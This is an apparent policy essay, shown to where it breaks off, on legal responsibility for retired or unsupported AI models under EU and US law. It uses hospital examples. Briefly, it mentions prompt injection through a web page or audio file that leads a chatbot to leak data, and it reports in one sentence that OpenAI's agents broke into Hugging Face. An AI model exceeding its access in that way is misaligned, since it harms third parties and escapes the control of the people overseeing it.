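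Medical devices are outside the Act because they have their own EU rules. The triage tool described earlier would probably be one of them.

### Security flaws and bad answers

The Act concerns weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. If somebody can hide a command in an audio file and make the dictation program send out patients' letters, the manufacturer must deal with it. If the program transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty", the mistake is dangerous, but the Act's repair duty doesn't apply because there is no attacker. Nor would it apply to a model that underrates chest pain in women.

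Some AI failures fall between these examples. A user who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules is exploiting a weakness, but the result may be only an offensive answer the user asked for. If a stranger can do the same through a web page the chatbot reads, and obtain someone's emails, the weakness looks much more like an ordinary security flaw.

A legislator could adapt the Act's procedure to cover harmful errors as well as attacks, but this would be considerably more demanding. A security engineer can often confirm that a hole is closed, but a speech model will always mishear some words, so the law would have to specify how many errors require a repair. The Act leaves compensation to product liability law, under which a missing update can matter differently.

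### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026) and cover products already on the market. The support-period rules and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. No manufacturer has yet had to comply with the five-year minimum, so there is no evidence of whether it lengthens support or raises prices.

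Products that reach the market before the 2027 date are exempt from the support-period rules unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. For downloadable software, the guidance treats every copy of a version as reaching the market when the manufacturer first offers that version. A dictation program first offered in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without the minimum support, as long as it wasn't substantially modified. Connected toys are counted individually, so a unit that first reaches the market in 2028 is covered even if its design is older.

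### Five years and the short life of a model

The obvious objection is that five years is far too long for AI. According to Kim's trackers, a model usually lasts 6 to 12 months, and few people would choose a five-year-old speech model if they could have a new one. Engineers who repair old models can't spend that time improving the current one. The cost might also keep a small company from selling the product in Europe.

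But those trackers measure how long developers keep offering their models, while the Act's criterion is how long people will use a product, which can be much longer. A factory may use a camera with a model inside it for ten years, long after the developer has stopped offering the model, because the camera still detects faulty parts. The short commercial life of models is therefore a reason for a minimum support period, since the developer will probably lose interest in the model well before the factory stops using the camera.

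The objection is stronger against a duty to keep hosted models running, which the Act doesn't impose. Repairing security flaws in downloaded software should usually cost much less than reserving computers for every old model, especially if the manufacturer can use the latest-version exception. It therefore seems reasonable to require five years of repairs for a dictation program, though guaranteeing access to every hosted model for that long would be hard to defend.

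### Manufacturers that predict a short life

A manufacturer could instead claim that nobody will use its product for long. It has an obvious interest in doing so, and AI companies could point to how often they release new models as evidence. The Act also lets manufacturers consider their competitors' support periods, so if every company declared one year, each could cite the others.

To limit this, the preamble allows a period of less than five years only where the nature of the product justifies it. The manufacturer must keep its reasons on file, and a regulator can compare them with how long customers have kept earlier versions. A claim that factories will discard a camera after a year would be easy to disprove this way, but a similar claim about a new kind of AI assistant would be harder to check because nobody has used one for five years.

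Subscriptions are a more respectable way to get a short support period. Some software stops working when the customer stops paying, and the European Commission's staff accept that its expected use can end with the subscription. This makes sense for antivirus software that is useless without fresh data. The staff also accept a support period equal to the subscription for some open-source software whose manufacturer earns money only from paid support, even though customers may keep using the software afterwards. A company could sell support for an open-weight model on those terms and stop fixing copies still in use as soon as customers stopped paying.

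The Commission's power to set minimum support periods for particular product categories is the best answer to these tactics, but it will need data before it can act, and manufacturers don't have to declare any periods until December 2027. Even then, companies may treat five years as the normal period for products that will last ten. The website cyberresilienceact.eu already describes five years as "the default, not a floor", which is the reverse of the Commission's reading.

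## The view that the developer stays liable while it controls the model or the model is in use

A flawed product is just as dangerous the day after support ends as the day before. Some people therefore think that whoever can still prevent the harm should be responsible for it, whatever the developer said about support. A stronger version of this view would hold the developer responsible for as long as anybody uses the model. EU product liability law largely bases liability on control, while the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, ties some duties to the model's use.

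### The case for following control

Suppose the company behind the hospital's dictation program ended support in March. In June, one of its engineers discovers that the speech model sometimes drops the word "not", so that "do not give penicillin" becomes "do give penicillin". The company could publish a correction within a day, but the hospital can't make one and doesn't know it needs one. If the company does nothing and a patient with an allergy dies, the fact that it had ended support is a poor excuse.

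If developers stay liable, legislators also do not have to guess how many years to require them to publish fixes. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to publish a fix in any year when the fix costs less than the injuries it would prevent.

However, if a company is liable because it can repair an old product, it could escape liability by giving up that ability, for example by deleting the weights, closing the update server and letting the engineers go. A developer that maintained its old models might then face claims that a careless competitor avoided. Tying liability to use would remove this incentive, but the developer would have to insure itself against claims over copies it can't see, repair or switch off. The EU has compromised by making control a factor in liability and ending nearly all claims after ten years.

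### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It treats AI developers as manufacturers and software as a product, whether people install the software or use it through the cloud. The Directive therefore covers hosted models, most of which fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

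A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large may expect, given how people will foreseeably use the product and how long it should last. A product isn't defective just because a better one exists, so a patient can't win merely by showing that a newer model would have ranked him correctly.

Developers may argue that a wrong answer is only information, which the Directive excludes. Under the 1985 rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product just because it had printed harmful health advice. A chatbot that gives the same advice resembles the newspaper in some ways. The patient has an easier case with the triage tool, because the hospital uses it to sort patients and the Directive's preamble lists AI systems as software.

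### When a missing update makes the manufacturer liable

Manufacturers have long been able to defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The European Parliament and Council removed this defence where a product is defective because it lacks an update needed for safety, provided the lack of the update is within the manufacturer's control. Having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company, is enough to count as control.

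If the triage model underrated chest pain in women from the start, the defence never applied. The rule on updates matters when a product was safe enough at first but became unsafe as circumstances changed. Suppose a new drug goes on sale in 2030, and a dictation program released in 2027 transcribes its name as that of a similar-sounding older drug. Lacking a name that didn't yet exist would not have made the program defective in 2027. By 2030 it is dangerous, and its manufacturer may well be able to correct it.

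A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under the preamble, that time covers the whole period of control. If researchers learn to detect a flaw in 2030, a manufacturer that still controls the model could therefore lose a defence that would have succeeded in 2027.

The article covers updates "necessary to maintain safety", without mentioning attackers, and that wording would include the drug name. A court might read the rule more narrowly because the preamble mostly discusses updates against cyberattacks, but the article's wording seems the better guide.

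The Directive doesn't require anyone to issue an update, as its preamble states. A hospital can't use it to demand a correction, and a manufacturer may choose to pay for injuries instead. Any duty to repair has to come from another law, such as the one that sets a minimum support period.

### Whether the end of support ends control

Announcing the end of support probably doesn't end a manufacturer's control, because the manufacturer can still supply updates as easily as before. In 2017, three years after ending support for Windows XP, Microsoft gave every XP user a fix. This showed that Microsoft could still update the product, although the new Directive wouldn't have applied to one that old.

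The announced date may still affect what people are entitled to expect. If a manufacturer clearly told buyers to stop using a program after five years, a court might expect less of the program in its eighth year. But a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes an injured person, so the liability caps in AI developers' terms don't bind the patient.

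The meaning of "ability" is less clear. A company that still has the weights, the engineers and a working download page plainly has it, and one that has lost all three probably doesn't. Many manufacturers of old products will fall in between, able to rebuild the necessary tools for a few million euros. The Directive contains no test of reasonable cost and no express rule for a company that destroyed its ability on purpose. Courts will have to settle both points, and they have had no cases yet.

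#### Hosted models

The developer has complete control of a hosted model until retirement, and deprecation doesn't change that. Anthropic warns that deprecated models will probably become less reliable, but the warning doesn't excuse the company if one of them injures somebody.

After retirement, nobody can get new answers from the model, so a missing update can't cause new injuries. Claims for earlier injuries survive. If a patient learns in 2029 that a model retired in 2028 misread his blood pressure, he can still sue.

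Rerouting to a new model is riskier for the developer, because the new model is different software and the developer remains liable for any defects it introduces. The developer can't defend itself by saying that the customer originally chose a safe model.

The shutdown could also reveal a defect in the integrator's product. According to the preamble, a product that relies on the internet may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. The same reasoning should apply when a model is shut down. For example, if a triage tool then displays "no urgent cases" instead of an error that sends the nurse back to the written protocol, the software company will have trouble defending its design.

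#### Open-weight models

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the triage company builds such a model into its tool, the company, not the model's developer, is liable for the model's defects. A developer loses this exemption if it charges for the software, or supplies it in exchange for personal data that it uses for purposes other than improving the software. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its cloud services.

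A developer that supplied the model commercially can't change the copy on a hospital's computer, but it can put a corrected version on the download page, and the Directive refers to the ability to *supply* an update. If the hospital ignores a published correction, the developer has a good defence, because it couldn't control installation. But a developer that knows of the danger and publishes no correction risks liability, even years after it stopped supporting the model.

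The developer's best reply is that new weights are a new product, not an update to the old one. This argument is fairly persuasive if the developer would have to train a different model to remove the danger, but weak if a small additional file or a changed setting would do so.

On this reading, ending support for a commercial open-weight model protects its developer from liability much less than retiring a hosted model would, because copies of the open-weight model can still hurt people. This gives developers a reason to keep models hosted, which would leave users with less control over when they lose access.

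### What an injured person can claim, and for how long

The Directive compensates private individuals for certain kinds of damage. Applied to the earlier examples, it gives these results:

| Loss | Can the person claim? |
|---|---|
| A patient's heart damage after a defective triage tool ranked him too low | Yes, including lost income and medical costs |
| Harm to mental health | Yes, if it is medically recognised and certified |
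| Family photographs that defective software deletes | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A hospital's corrupted patient files | No, because the hospital uses them professionally |
| The triage company's lost customers and revalidation costs | No |
| Discrimination or a leak of private messages, without other damage | No, though other laws may help |

The Directive therefore does not cover the most common burden of retirement, the work of moving to another model. A private user distressed by the loss of GPT-4o would also struggle to claim under it, because she would need a medically recognised injury and proof that withdrawing the model made the product unsafe, not merely unavailable.

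Under the Directive, an injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation also expires ten years after the product first went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. If a developer releases an open-weight model in March 2027 and abandons it in 2028, a patient who is injured in 2031 and understands at once what happened has until 2034 to sue. A patient injured in February 2037 has only a few weeks. After that, the developer owes nothing under the Directive, even if hospitals still use the model.

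The Directive covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must have written it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products, and lawyers have long disputed whether those rules cover software. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and the other models now leaving the market are among these older products.

Replacing a retired model can change that for the integrator. If a modification is substantial, the law treats the product as new and a new ten-year period begins. Where no safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also increases the danger or changes its nature. A triage company that sold its tool in 2025 and has to install a different model in 2027 could become subject to the stricter rules because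 the developer retired the original model.

### Who pays in the end, and who has the evidence

A patient can sue the triage company for a defect anywhere in its tool, including in the model it built in. The patient can also sue the model's developer if the model was defective and made the tool defective. Each company can be liable for the full amount. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the tool's design or in the triage company's instructions. Developers will often argue this, because a general model that performs well elsewhere can fail at triage when given poor instructions.

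The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other. The ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, so contracts that make the triage company cover the developer's losses may still be valid where national law allows them. If developers should pay because they control the model, this is a large gap, since a developer could keep that control and have the triage company bear the loss.

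The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and in many AI cases he could not realistically do this without help. Once he shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link that is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, if the patient shows that it is likely.

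Retirement complicates this because the disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". A developer that deleted the weights and test results before anyone complained may have nothing to hand over. The patient would then have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove. Even if the weights survive, a court may not be able to make the developer run the patient's case through the old model again. The preamble allows courts to require new documents that compile existing evidence, but a new test would produce new evidence.

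If an American developer closes, the patient may be able to sue the developer's importer or authorised representative in the EU. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might count as an authorised representative for such a lawsuit. EU countries may set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for cases where nobody solvent remains, but they don't have to.

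### The AI Act and the life of a model

The AI Act gives regulators powers over developers but doesn't compensate victims. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run and continuing through "its development, market availability, and use". Because the lifecycle includes use, the developer of an open-weight model could still have duties under the Act long after it ends support.

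A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The model behind the triage tool probably qualifies, but a speech model that only transcribes does not. The developer must keep technical documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that the developer must also provide information to companies that build on the model. Developers of many free open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties.

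Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties and don't get the open-source exemption. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce large-scale risks continuously, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The European Commission also treats later versions that a developer builds from the same main training run as the same model. The model's lifecycle therefore continues if the developer retires one version and replaces it with another built from that run.

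The guidelines don't specify when a model's lifecycle ends. For a hosted model that the developer has switched off, the natural reading is that it ends once the developer has also stopped using the model internally. For an open-weight model, on a literal reading, the duties would last as long as anybody runs a copy. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, is above the threshold, since Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it.

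Meta can't switch off the copies still in use, but it could follow reports of misuse, test the model against newly discovered attacks, and publish warnings or safer settings. The Commission expects measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate", which presumably means very little work for a model that hardly anyone runs, though how little is unsettled.

These duties also cover only systemic risks, which are dangers on the scale of the EU market or society as a whole, so a developer doesn't have to repair a model because one hospital's tool underrates chest pain. The guidelines are not binding and expressly don't apply to liability law, so a patient's lawyer couldn't cite the definition of a lifecycle to prove that the developer still had control.

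Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to recall them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work for a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the developer could take down the download page and ask people to delete their copies.

### Later amendments and the 2027 deadline

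The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that developers of general-purpose models that went on sale before 2 August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

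The Commission says this covers such models throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't require developers to retrain them where that is impossible for past actions or would be disproportionately burdensome. It doesn't explain what happens to a hosted model that is retired before the deadline, though presumably there would be little left to regulate. This gives developers a modest reason to retire old hosted models by next summer, to avoid documenting them. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o almost seven months before the deadline, though nothing suggests that it chose the date for this reason.

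The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Systems already on sale by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A triage company could also lose this exemption because it had to replace a retired model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can use a voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the commitments for models with systemic risk. Several of these commitments are relevant to retirement, although they were written mainly for current models.

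The clearest duty is to protect stored weights until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. Switching off a hosted model doesn't end this duty, so a company that preserves retired models, as Anthropic has promised to do, must keep protecting their weights. A large exception covers any model less capable than at least one that anybody can download. As open-weight models improve, most retired models will eventually qualify.

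The commitment to report serious incidents applies throughout the model's lifecycle. Once a developer learns that its model was involved in a death, it has ten days to send an initial report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It has 15 days for serious harm to health and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code doesn't specify whether the lifecycle has ended when, for example, a hospital reports in March that a model retired in January contributed to a death in December. Samwald and colleagues ask readers to interpret the commitments according to their purpose, which favours reporting.

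Other commitments weaken when a model leaves the market. Developers must update their safety reports at least every six months, with some exceptions, but only for their most capable models on sale. The Code also requires them to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions on sale, but not to retired ones. A developer must still update the report if an incident or a new discovery seriously undermines its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. This provision would be the most useful one for an abandoned open-weight model, if developers apply it to models they no longer offer.

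Developers must keep the main technical records for at least ten years after a model goes on sale, and incident records for at least five. In its transparency chapter, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) instead started the ten years for old documentation when the model left the market. That starting point suits retirement better, because it gives people who used the model in its last months as much time as its first customers had. But models last about a year, so the difference is small. Neither text requires the developer to keep the weights.

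The Code also has limited legal force. Following it doesn't create a legal presumption that a developer complies with the Act, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes; only formal European standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Meta, which declined to sign the Code in 2025, must still obey the Act but can propose its own way of doing so, including for old Llama models.

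### Warnings and recalls in American law

American courts imposed duties on sellers after a sale long before AI. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised these duties in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Many state courts follow parts of the Restatement, although it is not itself law.

Section 10 makes a seller liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. Four conditions must hold:

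- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know about the danger;
- a warning can reach them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

These conditions fit the earlier example of a developer that discovers, after retirement, that its hosted model misread blood pressure. The developer has the triage company's account details and could easily email a warning, and it shouldn't matter that the model is no longer on sale. The conditions fit open-weight models less well, because the developer may not know who downloaded a copy. It could easily post a notice on the download page, but a court might decide that the section doesn't require one.

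Section 11 is much more lenient. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government specifically ordered the recall, or if the seller volunteered to do one and did it carelessly. The drafters worried that a general duty would make companies pay to replace old products every time they designed a safer one. That burden would be heavier for AI developers than for most companies, because they release safer models every few months. One drawback of the rule is that a company that starts to repair an abandoned model risks liability it could avoid by doing nothing.

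Both sections apply to products, and American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas expressed in it. American law gives injured people a better argument about warnings than the EU Directive does, but a weaker one about missing updates.

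### California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, issue a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports.

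Neither law has separate rules for retired models, and the duty to publish a report arises at release. The incident rules could still apply after retirement, because a withdrawn model is still a frontier model. If thieves stole the weights of a retired model and somebody died as a result, California's SB 53 would probably require the developer to report it. The law also requires the largest developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, which should include those of a hosted model they have retired but kept.

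These laws offer little to most people who depend on an old model. They concentrate on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a triage error won't normally qualify. Many of the models retired so far probably also fall below the training threshold. Neither law gives an injured patient a new right to sue. The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, came closer to a rule for retirement. It would have made developers keep test records while they deployed a model and for five years afterwards. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's.

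### The dispute over new liability rules in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people sue when someone's carelessness with AI had harmed them. It would have covered some losses that the product liability rules leave out, such as those from discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

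Members of the European Parliament argued over that decision on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a new act to cover the testing and development of AI as well.

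Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the July amendments, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force. She accused the other side of "screaming for more regulation". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had also insisted at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act is enough to handle autonomous AI agents. But the disagreement doesn't strictly follow party lines. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, names Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law. Voss belongs to the same political group as Kokalari.

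Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds for ordinary injuries, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats AI software much like the charger. Her case is stronger on testing. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face last summer, and a company harmed this way can't claim under the Directive, which compensates only individuals. Kokalari is right that Europe has barely begun to enforce its existing rules, but the AI Act doesn't provide compensation, however well the Commission enforces it.

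For retired models, a revived liability law would mainly help people whose losses the Directive excludes, such as a job applicant rejected by an abandoned hiring model because of her ethnicity. She would still have to show that somebody was at fault. The developer would reply that it ended support years ago and that the employer chose to keep using the model.

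## The view that responsibility passes to those who keep using or changing the model

The developer's reply to the job applicant, that her employer chose to keep using an unsupported model, has some merit. Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own computers to summarise discharge letters, and the developer clearly announces that it will stop correcting the model in June. The hospital can switch the model off in June or carry on. It knows whether a doctor reads each summary before the letter goes out, and it keeps the money that the summaries save. The developer may know only that somebody downloaded the model, and it may not know even that much if the hospital got its copy from another website.

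A hospital that is responsible for an old model it uses has a reason to drop the model once the risk outweighs the savings. The argument for shifting responsibility is even stronger for people who change a model. A company that trains a model further on its own data can undo behaviour that the developer tested, and the developer can't prevent this.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the hospital chose to keep using the model. The hospital may have missed the announcement, may not know the model's faults, or may have no money for a replacement until next year, and its patients had no choice. Medical-device regulators have dealt with this problem for years, because hospitals often use scanners and pumps long after their software is out of date. They accept that responsibility can pass to the hospital, but they expect the maker to prepare the hospital first.

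### How a hospital takes over an old medical device

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which American, European, Japanese and other regulators agree on common guidance, published *Principles and Practices for the Cybersecurity of Legacy Medical Devices* in April 2023. The document classes a device of any age as "legacy" if nobody can reasonably protect it against current cyberattacks.

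The guidance divides a device's life into four stages. One such device is an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein and connects to the hospital's network.

During development, the maker should design the pump to receive updates, and should plan for when the supplier stops supporting its operating system. A hospital thinking of buying the pump should ask about both.

The support stage begins when the pump goes on sale. The maker looks for security flaws, issues patches and gives the hospital a software bill of materials, which lists the programs inside the device. The hospital installs the patches, protects its network and tracks where its pumps are.

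Limited support begins when the maker stops selling the pump, a point the IMDRF calls "end of life". The maker still helps but may be unable to fix everything, for example because the operating system no longer gets patches. It should tell the hospital which parts have lost support and how to protect them in other ways. The hospital takes on more of the work and should start budgeting for new pumps.

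When support ends, the maker stops all service, and the hospital becomes responsible for the pump's security. Ideally the hospital has replaced the pump by then. If not, the hospital should assess the risk of keeping it, separate it from the rest of the network, limit who can access it and plan its removal.

The hospital can do this only with information that the maker should already have provided: the end date in time to plan for it, an up-to-date list of components, the remaining flaws, and instructions for running the pump safely. When the IMDRF consulted on a draft in 2022, one speaker said that makers "can't just wash their hands" without giving users information about the risks, according to RAPS's *IMDRF proposes legacy device cybersecurity guidance*.

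The guidance is advisory and covers security, not compensation. An American maker must still report deaths and serious injuries involving its old pumps, and other laws determine whether it is liable for them. A hospital that takes on responsibility may still handle it poorly. The WannaCry attack, for example, disrupted English hospitals that had not installed an available patch.

### What American law requires of the maker first

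The IMDRF's plan depends on makers doing their part before the handover. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act makes some of this compulsory. It took effect on 29 March 2023 and covers "cyber devices". These contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, according to 24x7's *FDA Updates Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance to Address New Federal Requirements*. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated the triage tool as a medical device, the tool would almost certainly be a cyber device.

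To get such a device approved, the maker must give the FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security flaws after sale. It must have procedures that keep the device reasonably secure and must issue patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible if a flaw is critical. It must also supply a software bill of materials.

The section doesn't state how many years the patches must continue. The FDA has filled in some of the detail through guidance, most recently FDA (2026), published in February. Since 2023 this guidance has recommended that makers list each software component's end-of-support date. It has also recommended that they set up a process, essentially the IMDRF's handover, for transferring the risk if a device stays in use after support ends, and that they explain this process to customers in advance. But the recommendations are non-binding, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber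 Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) points out. According to Blue Goat Cyber (2026), a consultancy for device makers, the FDA could add binding requirements by regulation but had not done so by the middle of this year.

Section 524B applies when a maker asks the FDA to approve a new device, or a change that needs approval. It does not cover devices that were approved earlier and left unchanged, which are the most likely to be out of support.

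### What a hospital would need for an AI model

A hospital could reasonably accept the same transfer of responsibility for an AI model if it received equivalent help, but at present it would get only part of that help.

| What the hospital has for a pump | Equivalent for an AI model | Could it get this today? |
|---|---|---|
| The pump itself | A copy of the weights and the software that runs them | Yes for an open-weight model, no for most hosted ones |
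| An end-of-support date, given well ahead | The date on which the developer stops correcting the model | Rarely for an open-weight model |
| A list of the programs inside | The name and version of the model, and every later change to it | Only if the integrator kept a record |
| Known security flaws | Known errors, including the groups of patients for whom it is least accurate | Partly, but seldom for the hospital's own task |
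| A way to isolate the pump | An independent check on the model's answers | The hospital would have to design one |

This view can apply only to models that customers can keep. When a developer switches off a hosted model, a hospital that uses it has nothing to take over. The view could still apply if the developer gave the hospital a copy, but few developers would want to.

The last row is the most serious difference between a pump and a model. A hospital can disconnect an old pump from the network, and the pump will still deliver drugs correctly. Disconnecting the triage model would stop an attacker but wouldn't stop the model from ranking a woman with a heart attack too low. The only protection against that is a separate check that catches the mistake, such as a fixed rule for chest pain or a nurse who sorts each patient before seeing the tool's suggestion. If a nurse does that every time,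 the hospital may not need the tool.

A model can also become less accurate even if nobody changes it, as new drugs appear or the hospital starts serving a different population. The hospital would therefore need to test it regularly on cases with known answers. A large teaching hospital could probably manage this, but a small one would have to pay someone to do it, if anyone offered the service. Either might not be able to repair the faults it found.

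A hospital should probably refuse to take over responsibility for a safety-relevant system unless it has a copy it may legally modify, the developer's test results and a workable way to check the system's answers. If the hospital has all three, the developer has quite a good case for giving up responsibility, at least for faults the developer has disclosed.

### Governments that order users to stop

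Users can be responsible for unsupported technology without being free to decide whether to keep it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) requires federal agencies to find and remove unsupported "edge devices" such as routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. It issued this requirement as Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on 5 February 2026 (WaterISAC, *CISA Releases BOD 26-02*, 2026).

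Agencies had to act at once where a device could run a supported version of its software and they had not yet installed it. The other deadlines, which Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out, count from the day of issue:

- within three months, agencies had to list the devices they own that appear on CISA's end-of-support list;
- within a year, by 5 February 2027, they must replace devices whose support has already ended;
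- within 18 months, by August 2027, they must have replaced all the unsupported devices they identified.

According to GovCIO's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*, the timetable runs for 24 months, by the end of which agencies must have a permanent process for finding such devices.

SANS, a security training organisation, notes that the directive follows a White House budget office document, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource*. That document had already told agencies to phase out unsupported systems as fast as possible. In September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* also ordered agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls because of flaws that let attackers run their own programs on them. The new directive adds dates for every make of edge device, which suggests that a general instruction wasn't enough.

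The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, so it covers the large hospital system run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not private hospitals. In CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), the agency, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urge everyone else to follow it voluntarily. They argue, as does the preamble of the Cyber Resilience Act, that attackers use old devices to get into newer, supported systems, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the user alone.

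A similar order for AI models would be harder to obey. Agencies can check their equipment against CISA's list of unsupported devices. No government seems to keep such a list of models, and one would be difficult to compile because developers of open-weight models often never declare an end date. CISA counts a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or patches it. By that definition, an open-weight model is close to unsupported from the day of release if its developer does no further work on it.

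Removing a triage model is also harder than removing a router. An agency can buy another router that does the same job, but a hospital needs either a replacement model that it has revalidated or nurses who can work without one. A fixed deadline could push the hospital into using a model it has barely tested.

### When changing a model makes someone its provider

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. Someone who changes another company's general-purpose model can become the provider of the changed version. The Act doesn't specify how large the change must be. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The Commission considers this likely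 when the modifier uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

Suppose the triage company downloads Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A third of that is roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵. The company trains the model further on 200,000 old triage notes of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each, which makes 100 million tokens. A standard estimate of the computation needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

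6 × 405 billion × 100 million ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

The company would have to do about 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, which would take about ten billion triage notes of the same length.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original developer used and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This matters for abandoned models, whose records may have disappeared with the developer. For Llama, the fixed threshold would be about a quarter of the real one, but the triage company would still be far below it.

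A modifier that passes the threshold has fairly light duties if the original model had no systemic risk. It must document its changes but not the original model, pass that documentation to companies that build on the new version, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the stricter duties for such models.

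None of this obliges the modifier to correct the original developer's mistakes for an individual hospital. The rule also depends on who made the change. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, the developer usually keeps the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer modified the model.

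### What integrators and hospitals must do

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished products such as the triage tool. These rules are more useful to patients because they depend on what the product does, not on how much computation somebody used. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the triage company will be the provider of a high-risk system even if it never changes the model inside.

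As a provider, the triage company will have to manage the tool's risks, monitor it after sale and correct, disable or recall it if it doesn't comply with the law. The company must also have a written agreement with the model's developer that specifies the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this requirement, but not developers of general-purpose models. The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces doesn't explain how the company should get an agreement from a developer that has abandoned its model or closed down.

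#### When the hospital becomes the provider

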